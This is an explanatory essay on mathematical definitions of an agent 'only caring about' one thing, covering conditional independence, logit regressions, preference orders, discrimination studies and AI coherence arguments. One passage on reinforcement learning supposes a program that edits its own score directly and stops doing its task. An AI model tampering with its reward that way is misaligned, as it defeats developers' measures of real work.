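# Defining "only cares about Y": independence criteria for preferences and their limits

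## What it means to ask whether an agent only cares about one thing

People often explain a choice by saying that someone only cares about money, or wants a degree only because it leads to a job. An independence criterion for preferences is an attempt to define such claims mathematically. The common idea is that if an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, firm or program) only cares about Y, then its choices or preferences should not vary with anything else as long as Y stays the same. Several criteria fit that description, but they differ in what must not vary, which could be the probability of a choice, a ranking or the value of a gamble. The same agent can pass one criterion and fail another.

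### A question about a computer game

Matt MacDermott raised a version of the problem in a short internet forum post. As a child playing the online role-playing game RuneScape, he noticed a loop in his reasons. He wanted to kill enemies and complete quests so that he could level up and get better equipment, and he wanted the levels and equipment so that he could kill enemies and complete quests. In hindsight, he concluded that he played for fun and that everything in the loop served the fun. But could there be an agent with no goal outside the loop, one that wants X purely as a way of getting Y, and Y purely as a way of getting X?

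MacDermott distinguished this from circular preferences, where someone trades one thing for another and back again, paying a dealer a fee on each swap. His agent ends up with more and more of both things. To distinguish it from an agent that wants both things for their own sake, he suggested the condition that his agent would pursue Y only through X and X only through Y.

One reply asked for the mathematics, on the grounds that anyone who could write the idea down formally could probably build a system to match (though it might turn out to be some familiar kind of agent under a new description). Elsewhere in the thread a commenter reached for conditional probability. Picture an agent that chooses between two options on the strength of what it predicts about X and Y under each. Write C for the event that it chooses the first option. Then, on the commenter's proposal, "the agent cares about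 X only because it leads to Y" means

P(C | X, Y) = P(C | Y).

If an agent cares about X only because it leads to Y, an observer who already knows the agent's predictions about Y learns nothing more about its choice from its predictions about X. Swapping X and Y gives the condition for caring about Y only because it leads to X. A circular agent would have to meet both conditions, so the commenter concluded that P(C | X) = P(C | Y).

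The commenter began to doubt the proposal in the same message. X and Y might predict a choice without being what the agent cares about. One could write down a richer object, a function that takes the levels of X and Y in two states and returns "first better", "second better", "equal" or "incomparable", and it might still record nothing more than a regularity in behaviour. The commenter knew of no mathematical definition of "really" valuing something, for a machine-learning model or for a brain, and ended by allowing that equations of this sort may be the best anyone can do. (The equation on offer at that point for "he only cares about Y" was P(C | Y) = P(C). Read literally, it describes an agent whose choice has nothing to do with Y, so it was presumably a slip.)

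Philosophers have long argued about the same gap between choosing and wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that wanting is a disposition to act, while rival theories tie it to pleasure, seeing something as good, attention or a kind of learning. The commenter's doubt is harder to sustain under the action-based theory than under the others.

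### States, features and rankings

Suppose a gardener is choosing between plots of land. X is the fertiliser used on a plot over the season, in sacks, and Y is the harvest, in kilograms. A *world state* is a complete description of one way things could turn out, at the level of detail the model includes. If the model includes only fertiliser, harvest and whether the plot has a view of the river, then "3 sacks, 40 kg, river view" is a world state. A *feature* is a function that assigns a value to each world state, so fertiliser, harvest and view are all features here. Whether we can test the claim that the gardener "only" cares about the harvest depends on what the states include, because in a model without the view, no test could reveal that the gardener cares about the view.

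Economists more often have people rank bundles of goods than states of the world, which makes the rankings ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates this with a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which one someone prefers depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture, because she is evaluating what she can get out of the materials. Ranking world states avoids this ambiguity because the description of each state already includes the result.

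A *preference order* is such a ranking. A ≻ B means that the gardener prefers state A to state B, and A ∼ B means that she is *indifferent*, counting them as equally good. If she cares only about the harvest, then "3 sacks, 40 kg, river view" ∼ "1 sack, 40 kg, no view". Decision theorists usually assume that the order is complete, meaning that for any two states she either prefers one or is indifferent, but real people's preferences have gaps. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, which is different from thinking them equally bad. If the gardener is indifferent between two plots, a small bonus, such as a free cabbage, will lead her to choose the plot that comes with it. If she cannot compare her late father's plot with a more productive one, the same bonus probably won't decide her choice.

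The other usual assumption is transitivity, which says that for any three states A, B and C, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Indifference in the everyday sense violates this. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet the first and last cups taste very different. The same applies to a series of harvests that each differ by a single pea. So in a model, calling the gardener indifferent between two states has to mean that the difference doesn't matter to her, which is a stronger condition than her failing to notice it.

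A *utility function* assigns a number to each world state so that preferred states get higher numbers. If a gardener only wants the largest harvest, her utility function could be the harvest's weight in kilograms. It could also be the square of that weight, since squaring doesn't change the ranking. The sizes of the numbers only matter when she is uncertain how her actions will turn out, because she then multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*.

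### Means and ends

Something has *terminal* value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if the agent wants it for what it leads to. The harvest is terminal for our gardener and the fertiliser instrumental. (Strictly, she may want the harvest in order to eat, but the example stops there.)

The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the distinction precise with a simple decision system, which consists of a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome and the probability of each outcome given each action. In its example, someone's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 and the system picks penicillin. Penicillin has no utility of its own and is chosen only because it makes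 her more likely to survive. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the same utility function would recommend keeping the drug away from her. Likewise, if the gardener becomes convinced that her fertiliser burns the roots, she stops wanting it, though what she wants from the plot has not changed.

Strictly speaking, this system has no instrumental values, because actions lead directly to outcomes. They return when the model includes the events in between, such as fertiliser enriching the soil and rich soil feeding the plants. "Get rich soil" is then a useful subgoal, and the gardener can plan backwards from it without working out the whole season again. This shortcut works only while rich soil still leads to a harvest. The essay gives the example of a person who needs to get into a car to drive to the shop for chocolate. The person does not tear the door off with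 a steam shovel, although that would also get them into the car.

Moral philosophers draw a parallel distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value, which concerns what is good rather than what someone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces it through a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. If each thing derives its goodness from the next, the argument goes, the chain has to end at something that is good in its own right. A loop like MacDermott's has no such end, which is a large part of why it is puzzling.

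### When one fact makes another uninformative

The commenter's equation expresses *conditional independence*. C is conditionally independent of X given Y when learning X does not change the probability of C for an observer who already knows Y. Suppose someone watches the gardener choose between two plots a hundred times, with a different pair each time, and notes how the first plot compares with the second in fertiliser and expected harvest. The table shows how often she takes the first plot.

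| | First plot has the larger harvest | First plot has the smaller harvest |
|---|---|---|
| First plot has more fertiliser | 36 times out of 40 | 1 time out of 10 |
| First plot has less fertiliser | 9 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 40 |

Fertiliser alone predicts her choices fairly well. She takes the first plot in 37 of the 50 cases where it has more fertiliser (74 per cent) and in only 13 of the 50 where it has less (26 per cent). But within either column, the effect disappears. She takes the first plot 90 per cent of the time when it has the larger harvest and 10 per cent of the time when it has the smaller one, whatever the fertiliser. Statisticians then say that Y *screens off* X, meaning that X predicts the choice by itself but adds nothing once Y is known.

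### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that the gardener only cares about the harvest and that the fertiliser doesn't matter could mean any of three quite different things.

The claim that a gardener cares only about her harvest is a claim about her whole ranking of world states, and it means that no other feature, including the river view, affects that ranking. It does not imply that she wants as large a harvest as possible. If her cellar is small, she might like 40 kg best and consider anything more a nuisance. The claim also does not depend on how gardens work. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* discusses a bold claim of this form, made by a philosopher who holds that all of us care only about our own states of mind. If so, each of us would be indifferent between any two futures in which our state of mind was the same, and a mother would be rather unlikely to die pushing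 her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that the mother still valued making that choice. The essay objects that this reply shifts from the value of outcomes to the value of actions. The reply also makes the theory untestable, because one could have said the same whatever the mother had done.

A different claim is that fertiliser matters to her only as a means to the harvest. This claim concerns a single feature and depends on her beliefs about what causes what. She can want fertiliser purely for the harvest and still pay extra for the view, so the harvest need not be all that matters to her. And a gardener who cares about nothing except the harvest, but thinks fertiliser useless, does not want fertiliser at all. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* points out that the same thing can be both an end and a means. For example, a person may want to own a dog and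 also want the dog for company. Similarly, a gardener who takes pride in a well-dressed bed, and would go on dressing it in a year when nothing grew, does not want fertiliser merely as a means.

Or fertiliser may matter to her only as a sign of the harvest. Suppose the previous tenants were thrifty and spread fertiliser only where the soil was already good, and that fertiliser itself does nothing. Then a long fertiliser record is strong evidence of a good harvest, and she is right to favour plots that have one, but she would make no effort to get fertiliser, even for free. Good soil is a common cause of both the fertiliser and the harvest. The teaching notes *conditional dependence* explain that if two events are dependent only because of the causes they share, they become independent once all those causes are observed. So once the gardener has tested the soil herself, the record gives her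 no further information about the harvest. If fertiliser did feed the plants, the record would still be informative after the soil test. Yet her hundred choices could produce exactly the same table in both cases, because she responds only to the harvest she expects.

People who build AI systems have a practical reason to tell these claims apart. In reinforcement learning, developers give a program a numerical reward and adjust the program so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against automatically concluding that the resulting program wants reward just because it earns a lot of it. The paper uses the example of a person eating pizza. If she eats it while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that way of thinking, and over time she may come to care about reward itself. That is only one possible outcome,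 and the pleasant sound of the word "reward" is no evidence that it has happened in a program. One program might care about doing its task well and treat a high score as a sign that it has, while another might care only about the score and do the task to get it. As long as good work is the only way to get a high score, their developers may see no difference. If the programs then get a chance to edit the score directly, the one that cares only about the score no longer has a reason to do the task.

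## Testing the claim with choice probabilities

Probabilities only make sense here if something varies from one choice to the next. The gardener faces a new pair of plots each time, which we can treat as a random draw from all the pairs on the site. She also sometimes misreads a label or chooses in a hurry, and so takes a plot she would otherwise turn down.

To keep the sums short, let X be the answer to "which plot has more fertiliser?" and Y the answer to "which plot does she predict will give the larger harvest?" C is still the event that she takes the first plot. As in the earlier table, she takes the plot with the larger predicted harvest 90 per cent of the time, whatever the fertiliser, and X and Y favour the same plot in 80 per cent of pairs. Together these figures account for how well fertiliser predicts her choices by itself:

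P(C | X favours the first plot) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The 0.74 depends on the site as well as on the gardener. If X and Y agree in a share *a* of pairs, it becomes 0.1 + 0.8*a*. On a site where fertiliser and harvest are unrelated, *a* is 0.5 and fertiliser has no predictive value. The 0.9 and 0.1 would stay the same because they come from how she chooses, which is the reason for conditioning on Y. Conditioning on Y works only if her carelessness is unrelated to fertiliser. If heavily fertilised plots were so overgrown that she often misread their labels, X would affect her choices without her caring about it.

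The commenter's closing formula for "he only cares about Y", P(C | Y) = P(C), fails for this gardener because P(C) is 0.5 over all pairs, while P(C | Y) is 0.9 or 0.1. The formula holds for someone who tosses a coin, and for someone who looks only at the river view, provided the view is unrelated to the harvest. A corrected version requires that P(C | W, Y) equal P(C | Y), where W is all the other differences between the plots that the model includes. It also requires that P(C | Y) change with Y, and this second condition rules out the coin tosser.

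The narrower claim, that fertiliser matters to her only for the harvest, allows her to care about the view (V) as well. The condition is then P(C | X, Y, V) = P(C | Y, V), and leaving V out can give the wrong result. If tenants by the river use more fertiliser and she likes the river view, X will help to predict her choices even given Y. Neither condition involves causes, so a gardener can pass whether or not she believes fertiliser works.

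### When an experimenter sets the features

An experimenter might not leave the pairs to chance. If she decides herself how much fertiliser goes on each plot, X has no probability distribution, and the ordinary definition of conditional independence does not apply to it. Constantinou and Dawid (2017), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, give a definition that does. They call each set-up under which someone collects data a regime. Here every fertiliser setting x is a regime, and C is independent of the setting given Y if there is a single function w such that

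P_x(C | Y = y) = w(y) for every setting x.

So at any predicted harvest, the gardener has to take the first plot equally often however the experimenter spreads the fertiliser. The experimenter can also set Y, for example by telling the gardener what harvest to expect, and w(y) is then a single number for each announced harvest. But C has to stay random. If the pairs are drawn at random, one can reverse an independence statement and ask whether her choice is informative about the fertiliser once Y is known. That question has no meaning when someone chose the settings, because the settings then have no probabilities.

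Constantinou and Dawid also prove that C is independent of both the fertiliser and the session, given Y, if and only if fertiliser makes no difference to the gardener's choices within any session, given Y, and she takes the first plot equally often in every session at each value of Y. This matters when data from different sessions are pooled. Suppose she makes half her choices at leisure, picking the larger predicted harvest 90 per cent of the time, and half under time pressure, picking it 70 per cent of the time. Fertiliser makes no difference in either half. But if fertiliser and predicted harvest agree in 80 per cent of the leisurely pairs and 50 per cent of the hurried ones, fertiliser appears to matter in the pooled data. When the first plot has the larger predicted harvest, she takes it 82 per cent of the time if it also has more fertiliser, and 76 per cent if it has less. This is because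 pairs where the two agree come disproportionately from the leisurely half, where she makes fewer mistakes.

### The criterion as a regression coefficient

In practice people usually run this test as a regression. The standard model assumes that the gardener gives each plot a score, which adds up something for its predicted harvest, something for its fertiliser and a random error, and takes the plot with the higher score. If X and Y now stand for the differences between the two plots in fertiliser and predicted harvest, and the errors follow a suitable distribution, the result is the *logit* model:

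P(C | X, Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βX + γY)).

The criterion then amounts to β = 0. For the gardener with the two-valued features, each coded as +1 when it favours the first plot and −1 when it favours the second, γ is about 2.20 and β is 0. An analyst who left Y out of the regression would get a coefficient of about 1.05 for fertiliser.

This version lets us measure how badly the criterion fails. If X is in sacks and Y is in kilograms, the ratio β/γ is how many kilograms of harvest she would give up for one more sack. A gardener with β/γ = 0.01 strictly fails the criterion, but she is close enough to caring only about the harvest for most purposes.

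However, β = 0 is equivalent to conditional independence only if the formula is right, and the formula assumes that every extra kilogram attracts her equally. If she has a small cellar and regards anything over 40 kg as a nuisance, the formula misdescribes the effect of the harvest, and fertiliser may get a nonzero coefficient just because it helps to correct the misfit. The test can also miss a real effect of fertiliser. If fertiliser attracts her on productive plots and puts her off on poor ones, the two effects could average out to β = 0.

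### A record of Y with mistakes in it

The equation refers to the harvest the gardener predicts, but an observer usually has some other record, such as a note of what she said or the harvest that came in months later. Suppose this record is wrong about which plot she predicts will yield more in 10 per cent of pairs, at random. Among the pairs where the first plot is recorded as better, she takes it with probability 0.88 if it has more fertiliser and 0.65 if it has less. Fertiliser therefore seems to matter a good deal to her, although the way she chooses has not changed.

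When the record favours the first plot and the fertiliser favours the second, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the record is wrong. So X carries information about the true Y that is missing from the record. In the regression, the coefficient on fertiliser rises from 0 to about 0.67 and the coefficient on harvest falls from 2.20 to about 1.31. A larger sample makes these estimates more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

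If fertiliser tracks her predictions better than the record does, an observer would even conclude from her choices that she cares more about fertiliser than about the harvest. When X and Y agree in 95 per cent of pairs, with the same 10 per cent error, she chooses a plot with the larger recorded harvest but less fertiliser only 36 per cent of the time.

### Pairs that never occur

Every possible gardener passes the test on a site where the plot with more fertiliser always has the larger predicted harvest, even one who cares only about fertiliser. Y determines X on such a site, so P(C | X, Y) = P(C | Y) whatever the gardener's preferences. The equation with X and Y swapped also holds, so it is easy to obtain both independences at once. The regression can estimate only the sum β + γ, and every way of dividing that sum between the two coefficients fits the data equally well.

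Constantinou and Dawid give an example of the same problem. A treatment has no effect, so patients average 1 on an outcome whether they get the treatment or a placebo. In a regime where everyone gets the placebo, the data are also consistent with an average of 1 on the placebo and 0 on the treatment, because nobody had the treatment.

Real data are rarely this bad, but they may come close. Even at 80 per cent agreement, fertiliser and harvest favour different plots in only 20 of the gardener's hundred choices, ten in each direction. A rate based on ten choices has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An observer would quite likely miss a real preference for fertiliser that shifted her choices by that much.

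### A preference that only breaks ties

A gardener might always choose between plots by their predicted harvest and break ties by taking the one with more fertiliser, because she likes how a well-fertilised bed looks. She cares a little about fertiliser for its own sake, but if no pair in the data is tied, her choices satisfy P(C | X, Y) = P(C | Y) exactly. If the model measures harvests on a continuous scale, ties may have probability zero, in which case even unlimited random pairs would not reveal the preference.

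Something like this seems to happen in hiring. In *Breaking ties*, Chan, Rai and Wang had 451 people in the United States answer ten short questions involving counting and decoding, words or arithmetic. Some of them then acted as employers and, for each question, ranked four groups (men and women, with and without a college degree) by whom they would rather hire, with no ties allowed. They could earn £1 if a worker drawn mostly from their top-ranked groups had answered correctly. Other participants ranked the same groups by how well they thought each had done, with ties allowed.

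Men and women with degrees did about equally well, and most people who ranked the groups' performance put at least one of these two groups in a tie for first place. If employers had broken such ties at random, the gender gap in hiring would have matched the gap in believed performance. Instead, employers tended to break ties in favour of women for the verbal questions and men for the maths questions, and the maths result came from male employers.

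It is somewhat uncertain whether gender acted purely as a tie-breaker. A person who calls two groups equal may still think one is slightly better and would then choose it when forced to pick, so the choice would again depend on believed performance. Chan and colleagues also asked a third set of participants for percentages, which would detect most of these slight differences in belief, and the findings largely held. But the beliefs and the choices came from different people, so the comparison works only for averages and cannot show how any one employer broke a tie.

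### Dislike or a guess about productivity

For decades, economists studying discrimination have used this criterion to ask whether an employer who turns down members of some group dislikes the group or takes membership as a sign of low productivity. Here X is group membership, Y is the productivity she expects and C is the decision to hire.

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats an employer's dislike of a group as a "taste for discrimination". The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* says she has this taste if she would pay to keep her distance from the group. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that an employer who refuses to hire Black staff has to spend more on white staff. In the regression, this taste is a nonzero β, and β/γ is how much productivity she would give up to avoid the group.

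Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers could discriminate without disliking any group. An employer can't observe an applicant's productivity directly, so she uses the group's average as a proxy. Fang and Moro (2010) survey this practice, called *statistical discrimination*. In Phelps's model the groups already differ, while in Arrow's the employers' beliefs can create the difference, since people who expect to be turned down have little reason to train. In both models group membership affects hiring only through expected productivity, so Y screens off X.

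Checking whether membership still predicts hiring once productivity is held fixed may not be enough, because researchers typically know how productive the workers were, not how productive the employer thought they would be. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, work out what goes wrong when the two differ.

In their model, an employer combines an applicant's test score with her belief about the average of the applicant's group. In one of their numerical examples, expected productivity is 0.8 times the test score plus 0.2 times the believed group average. She hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a bar she sets. If she believes that men average 5 and sets a bar of 6 for them, a man needs a test score of 6.25. The table shows three employers who all treat men this way and require a test score of 6.75 from women.

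| Believed average for women | Bar for women | Test score a woman needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |

The employer who believes that women average 3 has no taste for discrimination. She sets the same bar for everyone, so her expectation screens off gender. The employer who believes that women average 5, the same as men, discriminates purely out of taste. Yet we could not tell them apart from any record of test scores and hiring decisions. For the same reason, researchers who send out identical CVs under different names can show that employers discriminate but not why. Identical CVs hold the evidence fixed, but two employers can form different expectations from it.

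Suppose the true average for women is 4.5. A researcher who assumes that employers know this will infer a bar of 6.3 in every case. The researcher will then find a dislike where there is none (when employers believe the average is 3) and underestimate it where it is strongest (when they believe the average is 5). Few researchers have allowed for the possibility that employers are mistaken. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. In 49 of them, the researchers tested whether the cause was taste or statistical reasoning, but only seven included a test for mistaken beliefs.

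One way around the problem is to give employers more evidence of the same kind. If each applicant takes four tests instead of one, employers' beliefs about the group count for less. For the employer who believes that women average 3, the gap between the average scores required of women and men shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.13. For the employer who sets the higher bar of 6.4, it falls only to about 0.43. In this model, comparing decisions based on one test with decisions based on four reveals the bars without asking employers about their beliefs.

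### Asking employers what they believe

Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they did ask. They recruited 589 people from the United States and India through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to act as workers, and each answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles, which listed age, gender and nationality among details such as favourite film and whether the worker preferred coffee or tea, and named the highest wage they would pay.

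The payment rule gave the employers a reason to be truthful. The computer drew a random number, and if the employer's offer was higher, she hired the worker at that number and received one cent per correct answer. An employer who only wants money and doesn't mind risk should therefore offer one cent for each correct answer she expects. Afterwards, the employers estimated the average score of each group.

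| | Gap in wage offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 |
| Younger minus older workers | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 |

Employers offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians, although the Americans scored slightly higher (by a margin that could easily be chance). Someone who conditioned on actual scores would conclude that employers' dislike of Americans was worth 2.79 cents. But the employers expected Americans to score 2.72 questions lower. Given that belief, they offered Americans 0.58 cents *more* than one would expect, so the apparent prejudice changes direction. For gender, the same adjustment reduces the apparent bias against men from 2.27 cents to 0.84. Unlike the random errors in the gardener's record, the employers' errors depend on X, which is worse because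 they can create the appearance of a taste of any size in either direction.

The beliefs could have been excuses that employers made up after setting wages. To check, the experimenters paid a randomly chosen half of the employers for accurate estimates, and those employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest. The 0.58 cents that remains after conditioning on belief is harder to interpret. Bohren and colleagues read it as a hint of prejudice against Indians, but all three wage gaps in the table are smaller than the corresponding belief gaps. Employers who dislike risk, or who give the profiles only partial attention, would produce that pattern even if they weren't prejudiced. The comparison also uses group averages, while the criterion strictly requires each employer's expectation for each worker. Across employers, the correlation between wages and stated beliefs was only 0.10 to 0.15.

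The experimenters then told everyone the true group averages and showed them ten more profiles. The premium for Indian workers halved, from 2.14 to 1.07 cents, as one would expect if much of it came from mistaken beliefs. The gap between men and women grew by 0.64 cents, because employers had underestimated the real difference in scores. Correcting beliefs can therefore make wages more unequal, because it brings them closer to productivity.

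Coffman, Exley and Niederle (2018), in *When gender discrimination is not about gender*, kept beliefs fixed in a different way. Employers preferred men for a task at which men did better on average, even when two workers had identical CVs. In a control condition that described the groups by birth month instead of gender, employers again avoided the group with the lower average. Much of the preference for men therefore did not depend on gender itself, though employers also showed some favouritism towards their own gender.

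Conditioning on belief can hide a preference, because people may believe what suits their tastes. In *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022), employers' responses to information about the productivity of Black and white workers depended on their implicit biases. An employer might keep a low estimate of a group's productivity because she dislikes the group, and then hire strictly by that estimate. She would pass the test, because group membership would make no difference to her decisions given her beliefs. A gardener who likes using fertiliser could pass in the same way, by convincing herself to expect more from every fertilised plot.

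## Testing the claim with a preference order over world states

The gardener who breaks ties in favour of fertiliser passed the choice-probability test because no tied pair ever came up. Her ranking of world states gives her away immediately. She prefers "3 sacks, 40 kg" to "1 sack, 40 kg", whether or not anyone ever offers her that pair. This suggests a criterion without probabilities, on which an agent only cares about Y if any two world states that agree on Y are tied:

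if Y(w) = Y(w′), then w ∼ w′.

Here w and w′ are any two world states, and Y(w) is the harvest in w. A feature that passes the test is a *sufficient feature* for the agent, because her preferences between states depend only on its value.

A gardener who is convinced that fertiliser works and one who thinks it useless can rank the states identically, because each state already includes its harvest. We can therefore use the criterion to test whether fertiliser has terminal value for a gardener, but not whether she wants it as a means.

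### Why passing amounts to ranking harvests

The notation w ≽ w′ means "w is at least as good as w′". If the gardener's order is complete and transitive, she passes exactly when harvests can be ranked so that w ≽ w′ if and only if the harvest in w ranks at least as high as the harvest in w′.

One direction is immediate. If she ranks states by harvest alone, two states with the same harvest have the same position and are tied.

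For the other direction, suppose that states with equal harvests are tied. We rank harvest y at least as high as harvest y′ if w ≽ w′ for some state w with harvest y and some state w′ with harvest y′. The choice of states does not matter, because if v and v′ also have harvests y and y′, then v ∼ w ≽ w′ ∼ v′, so v ≽ v′ by transitivity. The ranking of harvests is complete and transitive because the ranking of states is.

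If a utility function u represents her preferences, it must then have the form

u(w) = f(Y(w)),

where f gives a number to each harvest. Tied states have equal utility, so f(y) can be the utility of any state with harvest y. (With finitely many states there is always such a u.) The function f can have any shape. It rises throughout for a gardener who wants as much as possible and peaks at 40 kg for the one with the small cellar, whose preferences caused trouble for the logit regression.

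### When she cannot compare some states

Preferences with gaps need a different definition. The gardener who cannot compare her late father's plot with another may have no preference between 40 kg from his plot and 40 kg from the plot next door, although it matters to her whose plot it was. It is therefore not enough that she prefers neither of two states that agree on Y. They have to be interchangeable in every comparison, which means that for every state v,

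w ≻ v exactly when w′ ≻ v, and v ≻ w exactly when v ≻ w′.

The example of her father's plot fails this condition, since she prefers 41 kg from next door to 40 kg from next door but not to 40 kg from her father's plot. When states with equal harvests are interchangeable, swapping one for another doesn't change any comparison, so her preferences again depend only on harvests. This argument doesn't require the order to be complete or transitive. If the order is both, tied states are always interchangeable, so the two definitions agree.

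### Why every agent passes for something

A gardener who passes the test for the harvest also passes it for the harvest combined with any other feature, such as the river view or the phase of the moon, because two states that agree on the combination also agree on the harvest. If Y is the complete description of the state, every agent passes, because no two different states agree on Y. To find out what the gardener cares about, we might therefore look for the coarsest feature for which she passes, meaning the one that draws the fewest distinctions between states.

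For a complete and transitive order, a coarsest sufficient feature always exists, but it is just the agent's own ranking. Let R(w) be the position of w in that ranking. States with the same position are tied, so R is sufficient. If any other feature Y is sufficient, states that agree on Y are tied and therefore have the same position, so Y draws every distinction that R does.

Consider a gardener who would give up exactly 5 kg of harvest for a river view. She plainly cares about two things, yet she passes for the single feature "harvest in kilograms, plus 5 if there is a view". In this sense every agent "only cares about" something. An agent that is indifferent between all states even passes for every feature, so we should also require that some states with different harvests are not tied. (This condition does the same job as the one that excluded the coin tosser earlier.)

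The claim has content when we name Y in advance. If fertiliser, harvest and view each have two levels, there are eight states and 545,835 ways to rank them, allowing ties. Every ranking passes the test for some choice of Y, but only three pass when Y is the harvest: the larger harvest is better, the smaller is better, or all eight states are tied.

If no two states agree on Y, any preference order passes the test for caring only about Y. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, discuss a game that happens to illustrate this. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. A player who gives both payoffs equal weight values mutual cooperation at 4, mutual defection at 2 and the other two outcomes at 3. But her own payoff is different in each of the four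 outcomes, so she passes the test for caring only about her own payoff. To show that she also cares about the other player's payoff, we would have to add an outcome in which she gets 2 and the other player gets 0, which she would rank below mutual cooperation even though her own payoff is the same.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The same weakness is behind a long-running argument about AI. *Coherence arguments* say that an agent that does not maximise expected utility must be following a strategy that some alternative sometimes beats and never does worse than. Some people have concluded that very capable AI systems will single-mindedly pursue goals. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. Take any policy, meaning a rule for what the agent does after each possible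 history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and no alternative can do better. In effect, Shah has chosen Y to be "how often the agent does what it would in fact do", which he can work out for any agent after watching it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper might prefer apples, or might value exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else.

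Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Her example is a creature that only twitches on the ground. Coherence does not rule this creature out, because we can say that it wants to make exactly the right twitch at every moment. This shows only that the probability of such behaviour isn't zero, and coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

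Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes it upgraded for. The program might like costs with a large sum of prime factors. But if it really wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to fix this. Grace guesses that it would end up with a more consistent version of its old preferences and would be very unlikely to acquire a taste for strange sequences of purchases.

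This seems right, though Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans have remained incoherent despite it. Her reply also assumes that the agent has something we can reasonably call preferences.

Another reply makes no assumptions about what is inside the agent. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers agents whose utility depends only on the final state, and shows that some behaviour is incompatible with preferring any final state to another. Suppose a gardener can move to any plot each year at no cost, but always stays where she is. If she cares only about which plot she ends up with, staying on plot A when she could have B means that A is at least as good as B. But she would also stay on B when she could have A, so the two must be tied, and the same holds for every pair of plots. Either she has no preference about where she ends up, or she cares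 about something besides the final plot, such as the bother of moving. The proof assumes that she knows what each move leads to, and it fails if she is unsure of her current state.

Restricting Y to the final state excludes some sensible preferences. For example, the gardener may want to keep a promise to her father to work his plot for ten years, but the final state may not show whether she did. *Coherence* alone does not determine which features to allow. Someone has to choose them, and the test is meaningful only if they do so before looking at the behaviour.

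*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measurement. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and the target variable is whether it gets the cheese. The models, one for each level of competence, describe a mouse that optimises some utility function of the target and otherwise moves as randomly as possible. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the mouse's moves than random guessing does. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. On this scale, our gardener who takes the larger predicted harvest 90 per cent of the time would score about 0.37.

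A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, as expected, since f can have any shape. If we instead made the mouse's own moves the target, any mouse with fixed habits would get the top score, and we would reproduce Shah's construction. The measure also doesn't test whether an agent cares only about the target. For example, a gardener can score well for the harvest and still pay extra for a view.

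### Letting Y change with the context

A single fixed Y may be unrealistic, because what people care about depends on their circumstances. Someone who chose food for its rich taste may start choosing it for its health effects after getting gallstones. Economists usually explain such changes by new information and keep the ranking of fully described outcomes fixed, whereas Dietrich and List let the ranking itself change.

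In their theory, a property is a yes-or-no feature of an option, such as being sweet. An agent's *motivational state* is the set of properties that are salient to her when she forms her preferences, and she has a separate preference order for each motivational state. A *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, stays the same across these states. She prefers one option to another if the weighing relation ranks the first option's salient properties above the second's.

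Their example is a choice between four cakes:

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | sweet and healthy ≻ healthy only ≻ sweet only ≻ neither |
| Sweet | both sweet cakes tied ≻ both others tied |
| Healthy | both healthy cakes tied ≻ both others tied |
| None | all four tied |

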